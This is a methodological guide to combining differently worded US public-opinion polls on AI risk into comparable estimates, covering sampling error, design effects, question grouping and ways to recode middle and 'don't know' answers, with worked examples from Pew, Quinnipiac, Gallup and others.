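# Pooling differently worded polls on AI risk into comparable estimates

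## Why polls on AI risk cannot simply be averaged

Polls on AI risk ask the public how they feel about artificial intelligence, whether they expect it to do harm, and what they want governments to do about it. Pooling means combining several such polls into one estimate, much as election forecasters combine polls of voting intention. Pooling is easier for elections because most pollsters ask voters nearly the same question, which they rarely do on AI. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies and names inconsistent question design as a main obstacle to comparing the results.

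Two 2025 polls of Americans show how much results can differ between differently worded questions about AI. Between 21 March and 4 April, the market research company Ipsos (2025) asked about 1,000 US adults whether they agreed with this statement: "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." 42% agreed and 41% disagreed. Nine weeks later, Pew Research Center (2025), a nonpartisan research organisation, asked 5,023 US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. 50% were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. The Ipsos poll suggests that Americans are almost evenly split, but in the Pew poll five times as many people were mainly concerned as mainly excited.

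Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI*, compared these two results and complained that researchers, journalists and policymakers cite them as if they measured the same thing. But Second Raven paraphrases the Ipsos result inaccurately, reporting that 41% "said the reverse", meaning that drawbacks outweigh benefits. A person who thinks the two balance out should also disagree with the statement. The claim that only half of Pew's respondents were concerned is also wrong, because 88% were at least as concerned as they were excited.

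Averaging the two results, 41% and 50%, gives 45.5%, or 48.5% if the larger sample counts for more. But one poll measured doubt that AI products are worth having and the other measured unease about AI in daily life, so neither average estimates how Americans would answer any single question.

### What a poll estimates

A poll estimates a percentage for a large group, the population, by questioning a small part of it, the sample. Pollsters survey different populations, even when headlines call them all "Americans". Pew's population is adults living in the United States outside institutions. The Ipsos poll included no one over 74. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers adult citizens, and Fox News (2026) interviews registered voters drawn from a voter list.

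No sample matches its population exactly, so pollsters apply weights. If young men make up too small a share of the respondents, for example, each young man's answers count for more. In the YouGov poll, the weights ranged from 0.052 to 5.115, so one respondent counted almost a hundred times as much as another. The weighted percentage of the whole sample giving each answer is called the topline. Newspapers print toplines, and anyone pooling polls usually has only toplines to work with.

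Pollsters use either probability samples or opt-in panels. In a probability sample, every member of the population had a known chance of being invited, typically because the pollster drew home addresses or telephone numbers at random. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, and the pollster weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. Gallup, the American polling company, says nobody knows an opt-in member's chance of selection, because members are recruited through online advertisements or lists of airline loyalty members, and some seek the panels out. The amount of error this adds is disputed and depends on the question.

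### The margin of error, worked through

The margin of sampling error measures how far a topline might stray from the population figure because the pollster happened to draw these people and not others. For a percentage *p* from a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error is widest at *p* = 0.5, the value pollsters normally use. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,562 adults. The formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,562) = 0.025, or 2.5 points, which matches the margin Quinnipiac published.

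That figure is too small because the formula ignores the weights. Unequal weights make a sample less precise than its size implies, and statisticians express the loss as a design effect, a factor that multiplies the variance. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for 1,330 respondents. The simple formula yields a margin of 2.7 points, and multiplying by √1.68 raises it to 3.5. The sample is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 790 people. Where a pollster publishes only the standard deviation of its weights (scaled to average one), a common approximation of the design effect is one plus the square of that number. YouGov's standard deviation of 0.851 gives a design effect of 1.72, and with 1,128 respondents the margin comes to 3.8 points, again the published number.

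Polls do not all calculate their published margins of error the same way. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a margin of 3.3 points for 1,397 adults, "including the design effect". Most of the large apparent drop in precision since the 2025 poll comes from how the margins were calculated, because the 2025 margin would have been about 3.1 points with the same design effect. Anyone who weights polls by their stated precision should first recompute the margins on the same basis.

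Sampling error alone cannot explain the clash between Ipsos and Pew. The unfavourable answer trailed the favourable one by 1 point in the Ipsos poll but led by 40 in Pew's, a difference of 41 points. The two samples' published margins (for Ipsos, a "credibility interval" of 3.5 points, its equivalent for online polls) allow for a gap of roughly seven points by chance.

### Who asks, and how they find people

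Pew recruits the members of its American Trends Panel by post from randomly drawn home addresses. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. Of the panelists Pew invited to the June 2025 survey, 88% took part, but the cumulative response rate is 3%, because it also counts people who ignored the original letter, declined to join or dropped out later. The research company SSRS did the interviewing, mostly online and with 181 people by telephone. Pew is the sponsor, the organisation that pays for a poll and usually controls its questions, and SSRS is the fielding firm, which collects the answers.

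The Gallup Panel has about 100,000 members, recruited through random telephone numbers or addresses. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, picks households at random for its AmeriSpeak panel and recruits them by mail, by telephone and in person. The AP-NORC Center, which NORC runs with the Associated Press, polls that panel. Quinnipiac University's interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers instead of using a panel. YouGov and Morning Consult run online polls of people who opted in.

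The name on a poll does not show how its respondents were recruited. The Ipsos poll with the near tie used the company's Global Advisor online platform. For a 21-country poll that Google paid for in autumn 2025, Ipsos (2026) drew the American respondents from its KnowledgePanel, a probability panel, and those in the other 20 countries from ordinary online panels and "river sampling", which recruits people who are already online. ABC News, which stopped using telephone interviews for its full-length surveys in January 2024, also uses the KnowledgePanel.

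Some polls also have sponsors with a stake in the answer. These sponsors include the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign for stricter control of advanced AI; the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and children; TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies; and Google. Their polls can still be accurate and may use the same panels as disinterested ones, but the sponsor usually decides what to ask and what to release. Pollsters without a stake also routinely release only some of their results. YouGov's document from August 2025 prints eleven questions and notes that 66 more went unreported, so outsiders cannot tell what respondents had just been asked about.

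### Five reasons why two toplines differ

The table puts four general verdicts on AI from 2025 next to each other, all of them from American samples.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, March–April | Whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 42% | 41% | 17% (not shown) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, April | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day life | 38% | 44% | 18% no opinion |
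| Pew Research Center, June | Whether more AI in daily life makes them excited or concerned | 10% | 50% | 38% both equally |
| YouGov, August | Whether AI's benefits for society outweigh its drawbacks | 25% | 36% | 20% about equal, 19% don't know |

The unfavourable share ranges from 36% to 50%, and the favourable share from 10% to 42%. The rows differ in what people were asked to judge, the answer options, the wording, the pollster and the date.

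Poll results can change with what a question asks about, even when the respondents, answer options and week stay the same. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll asked the same people whether AI would do more harm than good in education, in their day-to-day lives and in health care. The shares expecting more harm were 64%, 55% and 45%, a spread of 19 points. Interviews by Second Raven suggest that people also picture quite different things when they read "AI", so respondents may be judging different things even within a single question.

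The answer options a poll offers affect how undecided respondents are counted. YouGov offered both "about equal" and "don't know", and 39% of respondents chose one of them. Quinnipiac's question had only two sides, and 18% gave no opinion. Options can also vary within a single survey. Pew's question about concern and excitement has no "not sure" option, and 1% left it blank. Its question about AI's risks for society, in the same survey, did have one, and 11% chose it. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's science and society research, told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, that a third of the public picked "not sure" when Pew asked whether AI would harm or benefit them personally. She compares them to undecided voters. The way the option is presented can also depend on the mode of interview. In the questionnaire for a February 2026 survey (Pew Research Center, 2026), web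 respondents see "Not sure" on the screen, while telephone interviewers read out "Or are you not sure?"

The effect of wording is harder to isolate, but the Ipsos poll provides an example. Of the respondents who split 42 to 41 on benefits and drawbacks, 64% also agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous, and 38% agreed that they make them excited. So the same people, judging the same products and services in the same agree-or-disagree format, split almost evenly on one statement but leaned toward worry by 26 points on the other two. Much of the apparent conflict with Pew therefore appears within Ipsos's own sample. The first real decision in pooling polls is whether to treat this as a difference in wording or to treat nervousness and net benefit as different quantities. Wording affects polls on other topics too. Gallup reports that estimates of the share of American workers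 who are remote range from 20% to 54% depending on the survey, mostly because of how the question is worded.

"The pollster" here means everything that stays the same across a firm's surveys: recruitment, weighting, population and mode. These can push results in a consistent direction, as election polls show when they are checked against the vote. Verasight, a polling vendor, cites an analysis by Enns and Rothschild of 355 surveys from the last two months of the 2020 presidential campaign. The 81 probability samples missed by 6% on average, well beyond their sampling error, and all of them overstated Joe Biden's share of the vote. Polls on AI opinions have no such result to check against, so a firm's results can keep leaning one way without anyone finding out.

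Polls from 2025 and 2026 may disagree because opinion changed, but the size of the change depends on the question. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026. By contrast, Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 50% a year before.

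The Ipsos and Pew polls differ on all five factors. Their two topline results alone aren't enough to tell how much of the 41-point gap each factor explains, though nine weeks is probably too short for the date to explain much.

The margin of error covers none of the five. It describes how much a result would vary if the same pollster asked a fresh sample the same question, with the same answer options, in the same week. Kennedy and colleagues warn in their methodology that question wording and practical difficulties can add further error or bias. A larger sample would not help. Even if Pew had interviewed fifty thousand people and reported its 50% to within half a point, its result would be just as far from the Ipsos result.

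### The order of the work

Pooling deals with these differences one at a time. The order matters because rescaling answers cannot make questions about different things comparable.

1. Choose the target quantity, the exact population figure that the pooled estimate is meant to measure. "Concern about AI" is too vague; "the share of US adults who, in June 2026, expect AI to do society more harm than good" will do.
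2. Group the questions that bear on that quantity and set the others aside, however good the polls they come from.
3. Reconcile the answer options and scales, so that a question with a middle option, a question without one and a four-point scale of worry become comparable. This is harmonization.
4. Separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the pollster, which is possible only if some firms ask several versions or several firms ask the same one.
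5. Follow change over time, so that an older poll still contributes something without passing for a current one.
6. Fit one model to all the polls, with the remaining differences estimated together and the uncertainty they create carried into the result.
7. Stress-test the result by making the other defensible choices at each earlier step and seeing which conclusions survive.

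## Choosing what to estimate and which questions belong together

### Writing down the target quantity

Researchers pooling polls need to define the quantity they want to estimate before they gather any data. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart argue in *What is Your Estimand?* that researchers should state this quantity in precise terms that exist "outside of any statistical model". For polls on AI, that means a sentence that someone could check against a questionnaire, such as the earlier example, "the share of US adults who, in June 2026, expect AI to do society more harm than good". The sentence should specify the date, population, object, time horizon and kind of judgement.

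The population here is US adults, so polls of registered voters do not qualify unless the analyst can adjust for the missing non-voters.

A question's object is whatever respondents judge, including who bears the effects. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford. The survey asked how likely 13 AI-related problems were to affect large numbers of people in the United States and around the world. Tests in the Center's *Appendix C* show that respondents thought 11 of the 13 were more likely to do so worldwide than in the United States. The difference was usually two to four points, but 7.6 for autonomous weapons.

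The example sets no time horizon, and many poll questions don't either. Dreksler and colleagues warn that answers about automation can depend on whether the question covers five years or a lifetime. Zhang and Dafoe tested this by asking randomly assigned groups whether AI would create or destroy jobs in 10, 20 or 50 years, or with no date given. The answers did not differ detectably, but each group had only about 500 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

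Pollsters ask for at least four kinds of judgement: an emotion (Pew's "concerned" or "excited"), a weighing of benefit against risk, a probability, and a policy preference. The same respondents' answers can differ sharply across these kinds. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 53% of US adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. At least 33% of respondents (86 minus 53) therefore supported the standards without expecting AI to harm them on balance. Pooling support for regulation with pessimism about AI would count these people as pessimists.

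### The harms that people call "AI risk"

"AI risk" covers harms as different as losing a job and human extinction. The table gives examples. Roser (2026) reports the Ipsos result in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

| Harm | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To oneself | Whether AI will do more harm than good in respondents' day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026) | 53% more harm |
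| To society | Whether AI is good or bad for society (Ipsos, in Roser, US, October 2026) | 17% "extremely bad" |
| To one's own job | Whether respondents worry about AI's impact on their current job (Dreksler and colleagues, UK, May 2023) | 14% worried |
| To jobs in general | Whether robotics and AI will cause net job losses (same UK survey) | 64% yes |
| Catastrophe | The chance that AI causes widespread harm globally within 10 years (Center for the Governance of AI, US, 2018) | 28% put it above 60% |
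| Extinction | How concerned respondents are that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The percentages do not fall as the harms get worse. Quinnipiac's respondents were more likely to be concerned about human survival than to expect net harm in their own lives, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. Most probably do, but the question did not measure belief, and some of the 14% who were "not so concerned" may also think the risk is real.

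A target quantity about catastrophe should also name the cause. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

### What respondents picture when they read "AI"

Even a carefully chosen target quantity cannot control what respondents have in mind. To investigate this, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement about benefits and drawbacks to 500 US adults, a sample matched to the census, on 30 October 2025. Overall, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. The 36% who had considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses or threats to privacy, split 31% to 39% against AI. Those who had thought only about effects on individuals split 62% to 10% in its favour. Weighting the two groups by size gives roughly the overall level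 of agreement (0.64 × 62 + 0.36 × 31 ≈ 51), so the numbers are at least consistent.

The group asked about society had only about 180 people. Its 8-point lead for drawbacks has a margin of error of about 12 points, so Second Raven's claim that the result "flipped" is shaky. But agreement was twice as high in one group as in the other, and chance cannot plausibly explain that difference.

The cause of that gap is less clear. Second Raven says respondents' answers depended "entirely" on what they were thinking about. But it interviewed them after they answered, and those who disagreed may have come up with job losses to explain their answer. The firm does not explain how it sorted the interviews into two groups, and it uses the study to promote AI-assisted interviews like its own. It also calls its topline "familiar", although Ipsos had found twice as many people disagreeing that spring.

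The public's idea of what counts as AI has changed too. In the 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents which of ten technologies used artificial intelligence, automation, machine learning or robotics, randomly assigning each person one of the four terms. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the results. Of the 493 people asked about AI, 64% ticked social robots and 63% ticked virtual assistants such as Siri, but only 36% ticked Google Search and 28% ticked recommendations from Netflix or Amazon. These low figures partly reflect inattention, because respondents who seemed inattentive ticked fewer boxes. The term also mattered. Answers differed significantly between the four terms for every technology except social robots, and 52% of those asked about automation ticked Google Search.

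Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) cite this test in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* as showing little difference between "AI" and "robots". They appear to have merged it with another experiment in the same survey, on whether these technologies need careful management, where the choice of term made no detectable difference.

By late 2025, people mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes 48 interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Participants often left out search tools and smart-home devices, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". The sample is too small to estimate percentages, but the answers match what most of Second Raven's respondents had in mind.

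Two polls with identical wording can measure opinions of different things if they are several years apart. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a fall in acceptance between two survey waves and notes that respondents may have changed their idea of what AI is, as well as their opinion of it. An analyst can't remove this problem from old toplines. Unless the pollster supplied a definition, the analyst should describe the estimate as opinion of "AI as respondents understood it at the time".

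### A coding sheet for each question

An analyst should fill in one coding sheet per question, working from the original questionnaire because press releases often paraphrase the wording. The table lists what to record, with a case in which each entry matters.

| Field | What to record | A case in which it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | The whole question, with any introduction | Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021 and "artificial intelligence (AI)" in 2026 (Roser) |
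| Answer options | Every option in order, and whether respondents could see "don't know" | Quinnipiac's question about human survival has four levels of concern and no neutral answer |
| Definition of AI | The exact definition or examples, or "none" | Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent five uses of AI, drawn at random from 14 |
| Preceding questions | What respondents had just answered | Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated five global risks before saying whether they supported AI development |
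| Base | Who had to answer | Gallup's 2026 World Poll skips the attitude questions for people who have not heard of AI (Lau and Nugroho) |
| Mode | Telephone, web or in person | Of the five polls in Roser's chart, only Quinnipiac's used telephone interviews |
| Dates | First and last day of interviewing | The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed from 16 June to 19 July 2026 and published on 10 August |
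| Sponsor | Who paid, and any partners | Microsoft is Gallup's partner for the World Poll's AI questions |
| Fielding firm | Who collected the answers | Ipsos ran the October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post |

Most coding sheets will have gaps. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI and found that they reported their methods inconsistently. Fourteen claimed representative samples but used "representative" in different senses. Where a pollster has not published a detail, the coder should enter "not published" rather than guess. The coder should also distinguish "no definition" from "definition not published", because only the first allows the analyst to assume that respondents relied on their own idea of AI.

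### When two questions may share a group

Two questions can share a group if they match on population, object, time horizon and kind of judgement, and if nobody could consistently take opposite sides on them. If someone could consistently answer "good" to one and "harm" to the other, they measure different things and need separate groups. Questions in a group can differ in answer options, survey mode, pollster and date, because later steps deal with those differences. If the wording of the object differs only slightly, a split-ballot experiment can show whether the questions belong together.

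This rule is stricter than the one some researchers use. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which pools political attitudes from 155 countries, treats "immigrants take jobs away" and "immigrants are good for the economy" as opposite measures of one construct, although somebody could believe both. Pairing them makes sense for placing people on a general scale of attitudes to immigration, but not for estimating the percentage who hold a particular belief, because the two questions would give different percentages even in a perfect poll.

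The direction of each question needs as much care as the grouping. The same researchers decided individually which end of the scale each of 286 items pointed to. Reversing 237 of them changed the estimates more than any modelling choice did.

Here is how the rule works on three hard pairs.

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked one random group of Americans whether AI requires careful management, and asked another the same about "AI and robots", the wording that the Eurobarometer survey used across the European Union. In the first group 84.4% agreed, against 81.5% in the second, a gap well within chance. The two questions can therefore share a group, though without this evidence they should stay apart because their objects differ. The result covers only the statement about careful management, since the 2018 respondents did distinguish between AI and robotics when asked which technologies used them.

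**Harm to daily life and harm to society.** Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and YouGov asked in 2025 whether AI's benefits for society outweigh its drawbacks. Both questions ask people to compare benefits with harms, but they belong in separate groups because the same person could consistently answer them differently. One of Gallup's British interviewees, who was "not so worried for myself" but worried about jobs, especially for people early in their careers, could give a favourable answer to Quinnipiac and an unfavourable one to YouGov. For the example target quantity, harm to society, the analyst should use YouGov's question, not Quinnipiac's.

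Roser puts Quinnipiac's question in one chart with four others, including Pew's on concern and excitement. He can do this because he does not average them. He claims only that negative answers outnumber positive ones in every poll, which does not require the polls to measure the same quantity.

**Threat to survival and harm without safeguards.** The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that half of Americans consider significant harm to humanity "very likely" if developers build advanced AI without adequate safeguards. Quinnipiac's question about human survival is a poor match despite the similar topic, because Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were and the institute asked how likely they thought the harm was. Extinction is also a much more severe outcome than significant harm.

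The condition about safeguards is the hardest difference to adjust for. Suppose a respondent thinks harm is 90% likely without safeguards and 5% likely with them, and sees a 10% chance that developers won't use them. The overall chance of harm is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5%. This person would be in the half of the institute's respondents who answered "very likely," but might tell Quinnipiac they are only mildly concerned. To convert one answer into the other, the analyst would need to know how likely respondents think it is that safeguards will be in place, so the questions need separate groups.

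### Two ready-made collections

Dreksler and colleagues describe AI SHARE, a database of about 1,800 questions from studies published between 2014 and 2023. Its creators recorded details of each study, such as sample size, country and sampling method, and the kind of AI technology, sector and topic for each question. These codes help an analyst find candidate questions, but they are too coarse to show which ones belong together. For example, two questions about AI and jobs can share a topic when one concerns the respondent's own job and the other concerns national unemployment.

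The database is also a poor match for the polls of 2025 and 2026. It stops in 2023, and 174 of the 189 public surveys that Dreksler and colleagues analysed are academic work rather than the polls that make headlines. Most of the questions (88%) concern what people know or believe about AI, and only 4% concern how they feel about it, so there is little data for estimating emotion. Dreksler and colleagues use the database to count the questions researchers have asked, not to combine the public's answers. Schiff's *Datasets & Archives* still listed AI SHARE as "Under Development" in April 2026.

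Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* goes further and gives one "agreement" percentage for each of 37 "semantic question groups". It covers 1,785 questions from 50 countries, but the group sizes add up to only 856, so more than half of the questions are missing from the groups shown. Ready Research does not explain how it sorted the questions, which answers count as agreement, or whether large polls and large countries weigh more in the average.

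The groups' name suggests that software matched questions by meaning. If so, mistakes are likely among questions that look alike. *Are Information Retrieval Approaches Good at Harmonising Longitudinal Survey Questions* (Li, 2025) tested automatic matching on survey questions from 1946 to 2020. Survey specialists who checked the results found that the models were poor at distinguishing questions that shared many words but asked about different sub-concepts. *Conditional Information Retrieval for Longitudinal Survey Harmonisation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by having a model name the concept behind each question before it looks for matches.

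Extinction is a good topic for testing what the averages mean, because Ready Research has three groups for it:

| Group | Questions | Countries | "Agreement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Extinction Risk Concern | 3 | 1 | 54% |
| AI Extinction Risk Perception | 5 | 2 | 28.2% |
| Concern About AI Extinction Or Catastrophic Risk | 13 | 10 | 49.2% |

The figures differ by 26 points, and nothing published with them shows whether the cause is the questions, the countries or the scoring. Scoring alone could account for the gap, since Quinnipiac's question about human survival gives 73% if "somewhat concerned" counts as agreement and 38% if only "very concerned" does. The third group also mixes extinction with lesser catastrophes, which do not meet the rule above.

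Mixing favourable and unfavourable questions in one group would be worse still. In September 2026, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected more harm from AI and 34% expected more good. If one pollster asked people whether they agreed that AI would do more harm, and another whether they agreed that it would do more good, the average agreement would be about 43.5%. It would be the same if opinion reversed. Ready Research's "General AI Risk Benefit Assessment" group has 124 questions from 37 countries and an agreement figure of 53.5%. Unless all the questions are favourable or all are unfavourable, we can't tell from that figure whether people think the benefits outweigh the risks.

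An average of this kind is most meaningful when the questions are nearly identical and come from one country. The group on support for banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) comes closest. Its five questions come from a single organisation in one country, and average agreement is 62.8%. If the wording stayed the same, that figure is a fair summary of what the organisation found across its two polling dates. It is not an estimate of current support, because it does not show whether support rose or fell between those dates.

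## Reconciling middle options and "don't know" answers

Questions in the same group can still offer different answers. In polls on AI, the biggest difference is whether a question includes a middle option, an answer between the two sides such as "equal amounts of harm and good". A question without one is a forced choice. Pollsters also differ in how easily they let respondents say "don't know" and in whether they count the people who do.

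Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a question with a middle option: 52% of US adults said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Those shares add up to 99%, so the question seems to have had no middle option. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports answers to an agree-or-disagree question with the middle option "neither agree nor disagree". The table adds 2026 results from three other pollsters.

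| Poll (2026) | What respondents judged | Negative | Middle | Positive | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March, 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% | 11% |
| Gallup, May, 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% | none shown |
| Verasight, May, 1,000 adults | Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks (agree or disagree) | 37% | 27% | 35% | none shown |
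| Pew Research Center, June, 3,488 adults | Whether more AI in daily life makes them concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% | 1% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July, 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 8% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October, 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% | about 1% |

These six questions should not be pooled into one estimate under the grouping rule. Pew asks about feelings, Quinnipiac about daily life and Annenberg about the coming decade. Gallup and Ipsos come closest to matching, because both ask about AI's general effect on society. Still, people compare all six, and the arithmetic of the middle option is the same for every question.

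### Five ways to recode the same answers

An analyst who wants one number from each poll has five common rules to choose from.

- Take the published negative share and ignore the rest.
- Subtract the positive share from the negative share. This is the net difference. (Annenberg's 39% is a net *figure*, the sum of 18% "somewhat negative" and 21% "very negative".)
- Drop everyone who took neither side, and work out the negative share of those who remain.
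- Split the people who took neither side evenly between the two sides.
- Calculate bounds, the lowest and highest share that could have chosen the negative side if everybody had to choose. The lowest is the published negative share. The highest is 100 minus the positive share.

| Poll | Negative share | Net difference | Neither side dropped | Neither side split evenly | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
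| Pew Research Center | 52% | 43 | 85% | 71.5% | 52–91% |
| Gallup | 39% | 30 | 81% | 65% | 39–91% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 39% | 21 | 68% | 60.5% | 39–82% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% | 21 | 62% | 60.5% | 55–66% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 57% | 15 | 58% | 57.5% | 57–58% |
| Verasight | 37% | 2 | 51% | 51% | 37–65% |

The choice of rule changes the order of the polls as well as the numbers. Gallup's 39% is close to the lowest published negative share, but dropping the middle option raises it to 81%, the second highest. A newspaper could then report that four in five Americans with an opinion think AI does more harm than good. The arithmetic would be correct, but 61% of Gallup's respondents chose another answer.

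Dropping the middle makes these polls less comparable, although it is meant to make them more so. The published negative shares range from 37% to 57%, a span of 20 points, but with the middle dropped they range from 51% to 85%, a span of 34 points. The span widens because few respondents remain in polls with a large middle, and in Pew's and Gallup's polls those few are overwhelmingly negative.

Splitting the middle and "don't know" answers evenly between the two sides gives the same information as the net difference. If *h* is the negative percentage and *g* the positive one, the even split puts the negative share at *h* + (100 − *h* − *g*)/2, which simplifies to 50 + (*h* − *g*)/2. The two measures therefore can't be used to check each other.

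Bounds need the fewest assumptions. They assume only that people who took a side when offered a middle option would take the same side without it. But the bounds can be wide. Gallup's are 52 points apart, while the simple margin of error for a sample of 3,270 is under 2 points.

The bounds also show that the six polls conflict less than their toplines suggest. A forced-choice share of 57% or 58% falls inside all six ranges, so no two of the polls contradict each other on their face. The overlap is only weak evidence of a single underlying share, because most of the ranges are wide and the questions differ.

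### If the middle group had to choose

Analysts can turn the problem round and ask how the people in the middle would have to divide for two polls to agree. Call the share who answer "more harm" *h*, the share in the middle *m*, and the fraction of the middle who would choose harm if pressed *x*. The forced-choice share *t* is then

*t* = *h* + *m* × *x*, so *x* = (*t* − *h*) / *m*

For Gallup, *h* is 39 and *m* is 52. The Quinnipiac University Poll can supply *t*, since 55 / (55 + 34) = 61.8% of its respondents who took a side chose harm. That makes *x* (61.8 − 39) / 52, or 44%, so Gallup's middle group would have to lean slightly toward "more good" to match Quinnipiac's result.

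Dropping the middle gives the same result as dividing it in proportion to the people who took sides, so it is often called proportional allocation. For Gallup, this assigns 39 / (39 + 9) = 81% of the middle to the harm side, nearly twice the 44% that would match Quinnipiac. The resulting negative share is also 81%, 19 points above Quinnipiac's. An even split gives 65%, 3 points above.

Proportional allocation still fails after allowing for Quinnipiac's sampling error. The poll's published margin implies about 3.4 points either way on the 61.8%, which puts *x* between 37% and 50%.

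The comparison depends on a bigger assumption, that the two questions would get the same forced-choice answer. Gallup asks about society and Quinnipiac about people's own daily lives, and Americans judge the two differently. ABC News reports that in the October poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of voters with a larger gap, in which 50% called AI good in day-to-day life and 37% called it good for society.

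So a forced choice about society would probably be more negative than Quinnipiac's 61.8%. Adding the 8 points from the October poll makes *t* about 70% and *x* about 59%, and adding Fox's 13 points makes them about 75% and 69%. Both are still below 81%. Alternatively, because the October poll included a question about society, its two-way share of 57.6% can be used directly as *t*, which lowers *x* to 36%. However, the two polls were five months apart, and "bad for society" may not mean quite the same to people as "more harm than good".

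Proportional allocation therefore overstates negativity in Gallup's data under all of these assumptions. The size of the overstatement is much less certain, since plausible values of *x* range from 36% to 69%.

By the same formula, 51% of the people who chose Annenberg's middle option would have to take the negative side to match Quinnipiac's split, which is easy to believe. The figure is 23% for Pew and 90% for Verasight. Neither is credible for people who chose a middle option, so those questions must differ from Quinnipiac's in some other way too. People can feel more concerned than excited and still expect AI to do more good than harm, which would explain Pew's low figure. Verasight asked respondents to judge a favourable statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

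Pollsters could measure *x* instead of inferring it. They could run a split-ballot experiment, giving a random half of the sample the question with the middle option and the other half the question without it. They could also ask a follow-up question, as they already do in election polls. In the October poll, Ipsos (2026) asked registered voters which party's candidate they would vote for in the congressional election, then asked the undecided which way they leaned. Only 1% remained undecided, while 7% said they would not vote. Pollsters could ask Gallup's 52% a similar question, such as "if you had to choose, would you say more harm or more good?"

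### Who chooses the middle and who says "don't know"

Many analysts merge middle and "don't know" answers into one category called "neither", but different people give them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked respondents how often they had used AI in the past month and what impact they expected it to have on the United States. As AI use increased, middle and "don't know" answers moved in opposite directions.

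| AI use in the past month | Negative | Equal | Positive | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (253 people) | 54% | 22% | 9% | 15% |
| Light (583) | 40% | 39% | 14% | 7% |
| Heavy (483) | 29% | 37% | 29% | 5% |

People who use AI were 15 points more likely than people who don't to say that the good and the bad balance out, and 10 points less likely to be unsure. These differences are too large to attribute to chance in groups of this size. Democrats (35%) and Republicans (34%) were almost equally likely to choose the middle option.

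Some researchers think a middle option encourages satisficing, in which respondents save effort by taking the first acceptable answer instead of working out their real one. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, a national survey, left out neutral midpoints for that reason, while acknowledging that the literature disagrees. If people mainly chose the middle option to avoid thinking about AI, we would expect it to be most common among those with the least experience of AI, but in Annenberg's data it is least common among them. That doesn't rule out satisficing, since experienced users can satisfice too, but it suggests that many of the people who choose the middle option have a considered view.

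That view is harder to interpret, because "equal amounts of harm and good" could mean a great deal of both or very little of either. The October poll shows how much such a distinction can matter on another question about AI. Ipsos asked which party people trusted to do a better job of handling AI and offered two middle options. 6% trusted both parties equally, and 49% trusted neither. A single "no difference" option would have combined these groups into 55% of the sample and hidden that about nine in ten of them trusted neither party.

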